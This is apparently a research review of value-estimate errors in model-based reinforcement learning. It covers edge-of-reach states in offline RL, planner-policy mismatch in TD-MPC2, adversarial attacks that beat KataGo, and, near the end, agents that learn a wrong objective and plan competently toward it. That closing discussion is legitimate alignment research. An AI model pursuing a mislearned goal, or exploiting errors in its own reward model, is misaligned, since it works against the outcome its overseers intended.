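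The experiment is also not a clean test of hallucinated values, because the warning signal doesn't measure whether a state is possible and the state at the cutoff is itself imagined. As Gupta and Lee point out, an earlier cutoff makes the agent rely more on the critic and less on the model, without removing the error. Rejecting unreachable states in a Dreamer agent would be a better test. Zhao and colleagues built a version of DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, that does this, but they didn't have enough computing power to produce results.

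## Why training can collapse even when the dynamics are exact

In Borderworld, a wrong prediction carried the arbitrary value of an impossible state into the values of real states. A perfect transition model would prevent that, but a real state can also keep an arbitrary value if training never updates it, and exact dynamics don't stop that value from spreading to other states.

The clearest case comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Many model-based methods for this setting train a transition model and a reward predictor on the recordings, start imagined rollouts from recorded states, and train a policy and a value estimate on the results. The rollouts often last only one to five steps, which limits the build-up of prediction errors, while a real episode can last 1,000. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach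 Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Performance collapsed on most of the datasets they tested.

### A target that training never updates

An invented chain of four states, A → B → C → D, shows how this can happen. In A, B and C, the agent can stop and collect a reward of 1, or move on and collect nothing. D is a dead end worth 0. The recordings contain only A and B, and the agent simulates two-step rollouts with a perfect model. A rollout from A can therefore reach C, and one from B can reach D.

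| Imagined step | State whose value changes | State whose value serves as the target |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | A | B |
| B to C | B | C |
| C to D | C | D |

Some rollouts end in C, but the agent also acts there in rollouts from B, so training updates C's value. D's value is used only to compute targets, so training never updates it directly. If the value network initially values D at 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, moving on seems to be worth 9 in C, 8.1 in B and 7.29 in A. The policy learns to head for D, although stopping in A would earn 1 and D is worth nothing. More rollouts don't help, because every rollout that reaches D ends there. An agent that could act in the real environment would reach D, receive no reward and lower its estimate.

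Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability that a rollout under policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ after $t$ steps. For rollouts of length $k$ from a given set of starting states, $s$ is edge-of-reach if

$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0 \ \text{ for some } \pi, \qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \ \text{ for all } \pi \text{ and all } t < k$$

(Their printed definition starts the second condition at $t = 1$, but $t = 0$ must also count because training also updates the states where rollouts start.) For models with random outcomes, they replace zero with a small threshold.

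They also prove that an error of $\epsilon$ in the value of the last state can reach the state $j$ steps earlier as $\gamma^j \epsilon$. A fixed error of 10 therefore never adds more than 10, so values can grow without limit only if there is feedback. Feedback can arise because one network computes all the values, so raising the value of C may raise that of D too. If D always came out 20 percent higher than C, each round of updates would multiply the value of C by $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$. After 300 rounds it would be about ten billion times as large. The policy strengthens the effect by choosing the actions with the most inflated values.

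### The evidence for edge-of-reach states

The first experiment tested MOPO, a method that subtracts a penalty for model uncertainty from the imagined rewards, on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The model's accuracy was changed gradually by mixing its predicted next states and rewards with those of the true model or a random one. MOPO failed as the predictions approached those of the true model.

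With the learned model and no penalty, the value estimates on Walker2d rose above $10^{10}$. Model exploitation through falsely high predicted rewards can't explain this. At $\gamma = 0.99$, values that large would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step, but the imagined rewards averaged 4.0 on this dataset and between 2.4 and 4.9 on the three datasets that Sims and colleagues checked, almost the same as the true rewards. Wrong next states could still be the cause, because an impossible state with an arbitrary value could produce enormous value estimates even when rewards are ordinary. Only the experiments with exact dynamics rule this out.

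In one of those experiments, a point moves on a plane and each action is added to its position. Rollouts started in a central square and lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 epochs, after which the policy began to move toward places with untrained values. From about epoch 160, it reached edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward.

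The researchers then repeated the training but supplied correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states sampled, and the agent learned the task. Transitions and rewards were exact from the start, so the wrong values must have caused the collapse. Unlike the tests that gave a trained planner the true dynamics, this experiment also corrected values. For a simulated robot, it would be much harder to identify the edge-of-reach states and compute their correct values.

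The main benchmark results cover three simulated robots, each with three datasets recorded by policies of different skill. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert performance. MOBILE was the strongest penalty-based method in the comparison. Under exact dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so all such methods have zero penalty and become identical.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned dynamics | Any penalty method, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
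|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
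| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, the average score of the penalty methods fell from 97 to 39. The score fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets, though two of the half-cheetah scores barely changed.

The last two columns show the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL). It keeps the rollouts short but trains several value networks, usually ten, and builds every target from the lowest estimate:

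$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i} Q^i(s', \pi(s'))$$

The networks tend to give similar estimates for states they have trained on and different estimates elsewhere, so the lowest estimate is especially low at edge-of-reach states. In the chain, ten networks might give D values anywhere from −10 to 10. If the agent uses the lowest estimate, moving on from C seems to be worth −9, so it stops in A.

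RAVL's average score was 94 with learned dynamics and 96 with the true ones. The comparison with the penalty methods slightly favours RAVL, because the researchers tuned one of its settings for each dataset, while the penalty methods had nothing left to tune once their penalties were zero. RAVL also doesn't learn what D is worth, so the agent would avoid D even if it held the largest reward.

On tasks with camera images, RAVL averaged 37.6 and an offline version of DreamerV2 averaged 35.5, a small difference given how much the runs varied. RAVL kept an uncertainty penalty in that test because the penalty improved performance.

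### Why penalties for model uncertainty helped

The penalties were meant to protect the agent from errors in the transition model. Sims and colleagues argue that on these benchmarks they mostly protected it from edge-of-reach states. These states tend to be far from the recorded data, where the model is more uncertain, so the penalties discourage the agent from moving toward them.

Their direct evidence for this overlap is modest. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty had correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 with the disagreement among RAVL's value networks, so it accounted for at most a quarter of the variation. The collapse under true dynamics is stronger evidence, because there were no model errors to guard against. An even more direct test would keep the learned model's penalty but generate the rollouts with the true dynamics.

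If the penalties mainly compensate for short rollouts, long rollouts should make them less necessary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with NEUBAY, a method that uses no penalty and continues each rollout until the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. As in planning, a longer rollout gives less weight to the value estimate at its end. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 0.53 after 64 steps and less than 0.01 after 512.

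The loosest threshold was the highest uncertainty on any recorded state and action, and rollouts using it often lasted 64 to 512 steps. Stricter thresholds ended rollouts sooner. The table shows average scores for four groups of tasks and gives each threshold as a percentile of the uncertainty in the recorded data.

| Tasks | 100 (longest rollouts) | 99.9 | 99 | 90 (shortest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
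| Walking and running robots (D4RL) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| The same robots, less varied data (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Robot hand (Adroit) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

When short rollouts failed, the estimated values were far above the returns the agent earned. Longer rollouts gave better results, even though they accumulated more prediction error because the dynamics were learned. The difference may be exaggerated, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the longest rollouts.

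With long rollouts, a small penalty made almost no difference to the D4RL average (79.8 or 80.4, depending on its size), and the largest one lowered it to 57.4. This supports Sims and colleagues' explanation, but not for every dataset. On one Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

Long rollouts also need protection against model errors. NEUBAY uses 100 transition models and a normalization step that keeps the predicted states from growing out of control. Ni and colleagues compare it with another method, ADM-v2, which can evaluate a policy without bootstrapping because it can run rollouts to the end of the episode. Long rollouts helped ADM-v2 most when it used a strong penalty, and very long rollouts could lower its performance when the penalty was light. Model errors and value errors can therefore both matter, and changing the rollout length reduces one at the risk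 of increasing the other.

### Do values generalize worse than dynamics?

The edge-of-reach collapse is a failure of value training, but it doesn't show that value networks generalize worse than transition models. In the chain, the agent needs a value for D but never a prediction of what happens after D. If the rollouts were one step longer, the transition model and the reward predictor would have to make predictions at D as well, and they might also be wrong. The main experiment couldn't test this because its dynamics were exact.

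The collapse also depends on short rollouts and fixed data. Sims and colleagues point out that learned models are already very accurate on these benchmarks, so model errors may matter more elsewhere.

A fairer comparison trains both kinds of network on the same incomplete data. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) did this with three-by-three mazes. The data contained every possible step in mazes with one wall, but only some steps in two mazes with two walls. One agent learned values directly from the recorded steps. Two others trained a transition model on the same steps and learned values from imagined rollouts of one or ten steps.

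| Data from the two-wall mazes | Values learned directly | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Only steps along the path to the goal | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Only steps from the farthest cell | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| None | Failed | Failed | Failed |

An agent failed if, in any cell, it preferred a wrong move in most of its 30 runs. In one of the two-wall mazes, the only way out of the bottom middle cell was to the right. Moving up from there was better in every one-wall maze, and the agent without a model wrongly applied this to the new maze. The transition model predicted the agent's position almost perfectly in both two-wall mazes. Whether a move succeeds depends only on the cell ahead, while the best move depends on the whole maze.

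Young and colleagues also prove a general version of this for deterministic tasks with a known reward function. Let $H_B(D)$ be the set of candidate value functions that satisfy the recursion for optimal values on every recorded step in the data $D$. Let $H_M(D)$ be the set of optimal value functions for all the transition models that fit the same data. Then

$$H_M(D) \subseteq H_B(D)$$

Learning a model first therefore never leaves more candidates, and it can leave fewer. If the dynamics have no structure, so that knowing one step doesn't help predict any other, both approaches leave the same candidates. In an open grid where the model had to memorize each step separately, learning a model did worse than replaying real experience as the grid grew.

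In the mazes, knowledge of the dynamics carried over to situations where values learned from the same data were wrong. This is direct evidence that values can generalize worse than dynamics, but it comes from very small mazes with hand-picked data.

### A learned model that beats the perfect one

Exact dynamics can also hinder training without making any value explode. In PanFlute, another task from Young and colleagues, each action activates the bottom cell of one of several pipes. The activation then moves up the pipe one cell per step and disappears at the end. The agent earns a reward only when the top cells of all the pipes are active at once, which requires one particular order of actions. With nine pipes, a sequence of nine random actions has about a 1 in 387 million chance of earning the reward.

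Agents trained in imagination with a perfect model did worse on some of the harder versions of the task than agents trained with a learned one. The true reward is zero unless every top cell is active, but the learned models predicted more reward the more top cells were active. This gave the agent a reason to activate one more pipe at a time, whereas the perfect model almost always returned a reward of zero. One type of learned model also got the dynamics wrong, predicting that all the top cells would become active when only most of them would.

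To test this explanation, the researchers froze models at different stages of training and used each to train a new value estimate for nine pipes. Models from an intermediate stage led to good performance fastest, even though later models blurred less and were more accurate.

In this task, replacing the learned model with a perfect one before training lowers the return, so the learned model's gain is negative under the definition by repair. Its errors had compensated for poor exploration. Young and colleagues warn that the same blurring could be harmful in other tasks.

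### Planners that act differently from their policy prior

Some of an agent's values can go uncorrected even if it keeps collecting real experience instead of training on a fixed dataset. In TD-MPC2, the planner chooses the actions, but the value estimate predicts the policy prior's return. Its training targets therefore use the policy prior's next action, while the stored experience contains the planner's actions. If the planner never takes the policy prior's action, the value of that action is still used in the targets, but real experience doesn't correct it. This resembles the problem with state D, except that here only the action is unfamiliar.

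Trying an overrated action normally corrects its value. Lin and colleagues use a six-state example to show why this may not happen when an agent plans ahead. From one starting point, the planner finds a reward of 10 and never visits an overrated state elsewhere, so that state's value is never corrected and misleads the planner when it starts from another point. An agent that followed the highest value would have visited the overrated state immediately and corrected the error.

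Their study also found an error of 746 percent for a humanoid on a sliding task, in addition to the errors already described, which reached 2,159 percent for a running humanoid. They compared the estimated value at the start of an episode with the policy prior's average discounted return over 100 episodes. On the running task, the error rose almost steadily over two million training steps when the agent planned one step ahead. When it planned three steps ahead, the error rose faster at first and then slowed.

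Their remedy, TD-M(PC)², changes only how the policy prior learns. It adds a term to the loss that favours the planner's actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the planner's action distribution, stored with the experience, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The overestimates became much smaller on all four tasks where Lin and colleagues measured them. Average return more than doubled on the humanoid tasks but improved only slightly on seven other difficult control tasks. In a test on two tasks, a policy prior that only imitated the planner did almost as well. The transition model and the value estimate kept their loss functions but learned from different experience.

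In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC), Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a similar remedy, which is to train the policy prior by having it imitate the planner. They found that TD-MPC2's policy prior performed about as well as the planner on a simple walking robot but far worse on a running humanoid and a running dog. When the gap between the two is large, even an exact value estimate can mislead the agent. If the policy prior would earn 200 from some state and the planner 600, the correct value for the policy prior is 200, but the agent will earn 600 because it acts with the planner.

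*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) measured this gap on a wider range of tasks. On the DeepMind Control tasks, TD-MPC2 averaged 657 with its planner and 367 with the policy prior alone. The averages on HumanoidBench were 761 and 224, and the success rates on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks were 67 and 38 percent.

They also found that, on a running dog, TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training and underestimated them at the end, with smaller errors than Lin and colleagues had reported. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Lin and colleagues used a trotting dog. But persistent overestimation is evidently not the whole explanation, as Spieler and Behnke also conclude.

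Across test episodes with a trained BMPC agent, returns tended to be lower when value errors were larger. The rank correlation was −0.74 when the policy prior acted alone and −0.66 when the usual planner chose the actions. The correlation may be weaker with planning because replanning compensates for some errors. Value errors may not have caused the low returns, since a fall could both reduce the return and put the robot in states that were rare in the value estimate's training data.

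Training TD-MPC2 without its planner reduced the mismatch, and the value errors for the agent's own behaviour were small, but that behaviour was poor. Spieler and Behnke used this version's value networks to evaluate the much stronger BMPC policy. The networks greatly underestimated the returns and predicted almost the same value for every episode. The networks trained with the planner underestimated the returns by much less and were quite accurate for episodes with lower returns. Their training data included the planner's actions, which produced better behaviour than the policy prior could.

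## Go programs that know the rules exactly and still misjudge positions

Go programs built like AlphaZero get their transitions and final scores from the rules, so their misjudgments can come only from the value estimate, the policy prior or the limits of the search. When a simulated robot's value estimate is wrong, its learned dynamics can be hard to rule out as a contributing cause. The Go programs also learn values from finished games, so bootstrapping can't spread an arbitrary value.

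In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. KataGo, an open-source program with an AlphaZero-style network and tree search, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began to attack it. They measured its search in visits per move, which are roughly the same as simulations, and estimated that it is superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

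### An opponent trained to find weaknesses

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary, a Go program built only to beat KataGo. It started from random weights and played frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones. During tree search, it chose its own moves in the usual way but used KataGo's policy network to generate KataGo's replies. It could query that network but not see its weights, and it had to win with legal moves.

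The first adversary exploited the end of the game. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Under the rules in use, which KataGo had trained on, that area earned no points while the stones remained. KataGo passed anyway, and the adversary won by passing too. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5 percent, but it won only 1.2 percent of those games. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86.

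A neural network can judge these positions accurately. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's, but its predictions of the final score had a mean squared error of about 3, compared with about 50,000 for KataGo's.

The adversary could no longer win with this attack once KataGo used a small search of 32 visits. This is probably because the search only has to look one move beyond KataGo's own pass. If the opponent passes too, the game ends and the search can use the exact score from the rules instead of the wrong estimate.

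Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which found a different weakness. This adversary places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. This "cyclic" attack also works against the original, unrestricted KataGo.

| KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate | Games |
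|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits per move | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits per move | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits per move | 72% | 50 |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance. In both, KataGo ran many parallel search threads, which makes it slightly weaker for the same number of visits. But even with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost most of its games.

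The adversary loses to amateurs, and its training took 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. It beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness, which other programs share. With no further training, it won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records. Without computer assistance, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

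### KataGo's estimate as the game turns

In a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly first. The adversary's estimate is less extreme and changes much more slowly.

A high estimate is not always a mistake. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring, with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. Up to that point, 99 percent was a fair estimate for a player who would find the move. The value estimate is clearly wrong between the last chance to save the ring and the moment the estimate drops.

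KataGo's estimate during that period might even be accurate as a prediction of games against itself, which is what it is trained to predict, because a copy of KataGo might also overlook the capture. Wang and colleagues built a board on which black can always win by a simple strategy of connecting its groups. When KataGo played both sides, black lost 40 percent of the time. Exact scoring therefore doesn't guarantee correct values, because the training results come from players who share the same weakness.

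### Wrong values, a misleading prior or too little search

The most direct evidence against the value estimate comes from pairs of nearly identical positions. Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones to break a ring, but kept the best move, the safety of every group and who was ahead the same. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently. These evaluations used no search, so neither the policy prior nor a lack of search can explain the difference.

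David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, so the network counts the same empty points several times and greatly overestimates the group's safety. Wang and colleagues did not confirm this, but found that breaking a ring strongly changed a few channels in one late layer of the network. Training KataGo on such positions changed the same channels.

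The policy prior is also wrong. Without search, KataGo chooses moves from the prior and doesn't use its value estimate, yet it lost every game played this way. The two faults are connected because the prior is trained to imitate a search that relies on the value estimate, and a single network produces both the prior and the value estimate.

To test the effect of search, Pelrine and colleagues took positions where KataGo had its last chance to win in games it lost, gave it more visits, and checked whether it ranked a winning move first. In the second group below, the capture came only three moves after the mistake.

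| Visits | Correct in ten positions with a clear winning move | Correct in six positions with a three-move trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

In the sixth three-move trap, 1 million visits were not enough for KataGo, but 2.5 million were. A search of this size can easily look three moves ahead, so it must have spent most of its visits on other moves. With about 200 legal moves per turn, there are about 8 million three-move sequences. A good policy prior would reduce these to a handful. Since KataGo needed more than a million visits, its prior probably gave the key moves a low probability.

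An invented example shows how wrong values can also delay the discovery. Suppose KataGo is choosing between a safe move worth 0.95 and a careless one that lets the opponent capture the ring. After the capture the true value is 0, but the network gives every earlier position in that branch a value of 0.99. If a fraction $f$ of the visits to the branch reach the capture, its average value is

$$(1-f) \times 0.99 + f \times 0$$

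The safe move looks better only once $f$ exceeds about 4 percent. Until the search reaches the capture, the opponent's moves towards it look no more dangerous than any others, so they receive few visits. After that, the search gives those moves more visits as the opponent's best replies, and the average falls quickly. This may be why KataGo's estimated chance of winning drops so suddenly.

In other positions, the capture is probably too far ahead for the search to find. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits and 25 that it lost with 10 million. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to avoid it in the first set and 8.4 moves in the second. The adversary in the second set had trained against KataGo using more search and had apparently learned to set longer traps. KataGo still chose a losing move with 1 billion visits in five further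 positions, taken from games it had lost with 1 million.

The value estimate is therefore wrong before any search begins, and the prior and the depth of the trap affect how much search is needed to correct it. The experiments don't show how many games KataGo would win if only the value estimate or only the prior were fixed. Finding out would require running the same search with correct values, and again with a prior that doesn't give the capturing moves too little probability.

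### Training against the attack

Further training is the nearest thing to such a repair. In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions based on the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9 percent of games against the new network without search and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. The rules had not changed, so better networks were the main reason for the recovery, but training had changed both the value estimate and the policy prior.

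The repair did not extend to new versions of the attack. After more training against the improved networks, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on attack positions, to which Wu kept adding new examples. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program that used a different kind of network, a vision transformer. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defence. The table shows the new adversaries' win rates at three levels of search, where the paper reports them.

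| Defended network | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by the last adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
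| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% |

KataGo's developers could easily defend against any particular attack. After Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network to KataGo's training, the gift attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network, and the cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65 to 3 percent. But a further 293 GPU-days of training, less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the May 2024 network, produced an adversary that captured larger rings and won 75 percent of games.

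The nine rounds had a similar result. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had already met. The next adversary then varied the size, position or contents of the ring. The same defence works against all these rings, so the differences hardly matter to a human player. KataGo's networks learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning this general defence.

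In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo misjudged the consequences of this rule even though it had trained with it and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

More search also defends better against the gift attack than against the cyclic attack. The gift attack's success rate falls steeply above 1,024 visits, probably because the loss always comes the same small number of moves after the mistake. A cyclic trap can take many more moves. To beat the strongest cyclic adversaries, KataGo needed a larger increase in search than it needed to beat a copy of itself whose search was held fixed.

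### Is the network design to blame?

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails when the group forms a large ring. A transformer can compare distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play until it played at about the level of a top professional.

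The transformer made the same kind of mistake. On an 11×11 board where black was winning, it gave white a 79.9 percent chance of winning after 512 visits. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7 percent. More search corrected the error here, lowering the estimate for the original position to 6.5 percent at 2,048 visits. The first cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, also beat this one in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits.

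*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had more success with a network that combines both designs. On 24 games from the original attack, its mean squared error on ring-shaped groups was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for a purely convolutional network. The probability of a successful attack fell from 70 to 24 percent. However, if values range from −1 to 1, as in AlphaZero, always guessing 0 would give an error of 1, so the better network was still unreliable on these positions. The paper also used fixed games and did not train a new adversary against the network, the step that defeated the other defences.

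Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they share. Self-play can't be the only cause, because Ju and colleagues tested networks that had learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was also badly wrong about rings. The more basic problem may be that both kinds of training data contain few ring-shaped groups.

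It is unclear how well the latest KataGo networks resist these attacks. The first "b28" network appeared in May 2024, according to the project's news page. The b28 networks are larger and stronger than the ones Tseng and colleagues attacked, and no published study appears to have trained an adversary against them. KataGo now also supports transformers, but the results so far give little reason to expect that a change of design alone will remove the weakness.

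### Adversaries and ordinary distribution shift

Playing an opponent that searches for weaknesses differs from ordinary distribution shift. The cyclic adversary played about a million training games, and rings are very uncommon in normal play. Many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness. The adversary's 97 percent win rate therefore shows how badly KataGo can fail, but it doesn't measure how often KataGo's values are wrong in new positions that nobody has selected.

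Go programs also make serious mistakes when no program is searching for their weaknesses. One example is the ladder, a capturing sequence that zigzags across the board and gives each side only one sensible move at a time. Its outcome often depends on a stone on the far side of the board. Beginners learn to follow ladders early, but according to Wang and colleagues, Go programs can misjudge them even with thousands of visits. Wu solved the problem in KataGo by adding a hand-written ladder solver to the network's inputs. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network judged 59 percent of ladders from human games correctly, and their combined network judged 80 percent correctly.

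Complicated openings cause similar trouble. The vision transformer lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until Wu added positions from that opening to the training data. Evaluations can also change with deeper analysis alone. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that a much larger analysis of openings on the 9x9 board left most of the drawn lines stable but changed some other evaluations considerably.

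A program's own search can also lead it towards positions that it overrates, as happens in model exploitation. KataGo helps to build the ring, probably because its network gives the resulting position a very high value, so the adversary only has to offer the opportunity. Any planner that searches for high estimated values might move towards such errors, though it would reach them less reliably without an opponent.

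These examples show that value errors under exact rules also occur outside adversarial play, but they don't provide a rate for ordinary shift. They also can't show whether the value estimate would fail before a learned transition model, because KataGo doesn't have one. Learned rules might hold up better than the value estimate, since placing a stone usually changes only one point, while the value of a position depends on the whole board. When Guei and colleagues decoded MuZero's predictions in 9×9 Go, the positions roughly followed the real game. However, whether a large ring is captured depends on every point next to its stones, so a learned transition model might leave a captured ring on the board. The agent would then have a wrong position as well as a wrong value. One could test this by training an adversary against MuZero, then repeating the games with the true rules in MuZero's search.

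## Whether a wrong reward or value estimate is a wrong objective

When KataGo gives a lost position a 99 percent chance of winning, it wrongly predicts the outcome, but its objective is still to win. An agent whose reward predictor gives a high reward for touching a wall has a different fault, since it may predict what will happen correctly and still head for the wall.

A value estimate can fail even when the agent has not learned a wrong objective, as the Go results show. A wrong learned objective means that the agent's behaviour or internal evaluation aims at something other than the reward it was trained on. Errors in the reward predictor are better evidence of a wrong objective, though not conclusive. Treating the transition model as the agent's knowledge and the other two components as its goals is therefore inaccurate, especially for the value estimate.

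### What a value estimate contains

For a fixed policy, let $r$ be the list of expected rewards in each state and $P$ the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another. The recursion for values is then $V = r + \gamma P V$, which has the solution

$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $P$ depends on both the policy and the dynamics:

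$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

A value estimate combines a reward, an assumed policy and knowledge of consequences, so an error in any of them can make the estimate wrong.

Suppose a robot at a junction has an even chance of reaching a charging dock, which is worth 1 point, or a dead end, which is worth nothing. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the junction is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.45$. An estimate of 0.9 could come from any of three mistakes: the robot treats the dock as worth 2 points, it is wrong about where the corridors lead and expects to reach the dock every time, or the estimate is for a better policy than the one the robot follows.

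An agent's behaviour can also fail to show whether its transition model or its reward function is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong transition model makes an agent prefer the worse of two policies, some wrong reward function would produce the same preference with correct transitions. The proof constructs a function that rewards whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one. The converse doesn't always hold. For example, if the true reward depends only on which of two buttons the agent presses, a wrong reward function can make always pressing the wrong button look better, but a wrong transition model can't.

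### Holding the reward fixed

To tell the two kinds of error apart, one can hold the agent's own standard of success fixed and compute the correct values for it. Let $r$ be the intended reward and $\hat r$ the reward by which the agent scores outcomes. $V_r$ and $V_{\hat r}$ are the correct values for each, using the true dynamics and the policy that the estimate is meant to evaluate. The error in the learned value $\hat V$ is then

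$$\hat V - V_r = \underbrace{(\hat V - V_{\hat r})}_{\text{about consequences}} + \underbrace{(I - \gamma P)^{-1}(\hat r - r)}_{\text{about what counts as success}}$$

The first term includes mistakes about what the agent or its opponent will do. KataGo gets its final score from the rules, so $\hat r = r$, the second term is zero, and all of its error is about consequences.

Now suppose an agent is one step from a bare wall, and its reward predictor gives 10 points for touching it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent's value estimate is 9, which is correct for the predicted reward. But if the wall is worth nothing and the episode ends there, the intended value is 0, so the whole error is about what counts as success.

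The two agents should also respond differently to better information about consequences. With more search, KataGo found the winning move in more of the positions where it had gone wrong. Better information would only make the other agent reach the wall more reliably. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if a planner has a biased reward predictor, improving its learned transition model could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

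The test needs a source for $\hat r$ other than the value estimate, because any value estimate is correct for some reward, namely $(I - \gamma P)\hat V$. KataGo's value estimate alone would therefore fit an agent that seeks large rings and judges them perfectly. The rules and the search give us reason to reject that description, because KataGo discards its estimate once the search reaches a lost game. We can't make this check on an agent that has only a value estimate and a policy.

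A wrong reward prediction isn't always a wrong objective either. If a blurred camera image makes a lamp look like a coin, the reward predictor may be wrong about what is there, and a clearer image would correct the error. But a predictor may also have learned to reward the wrong things. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how reward models that learn from human preferences can depend on features that merely accompanied the preferred outcomes in training.

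### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

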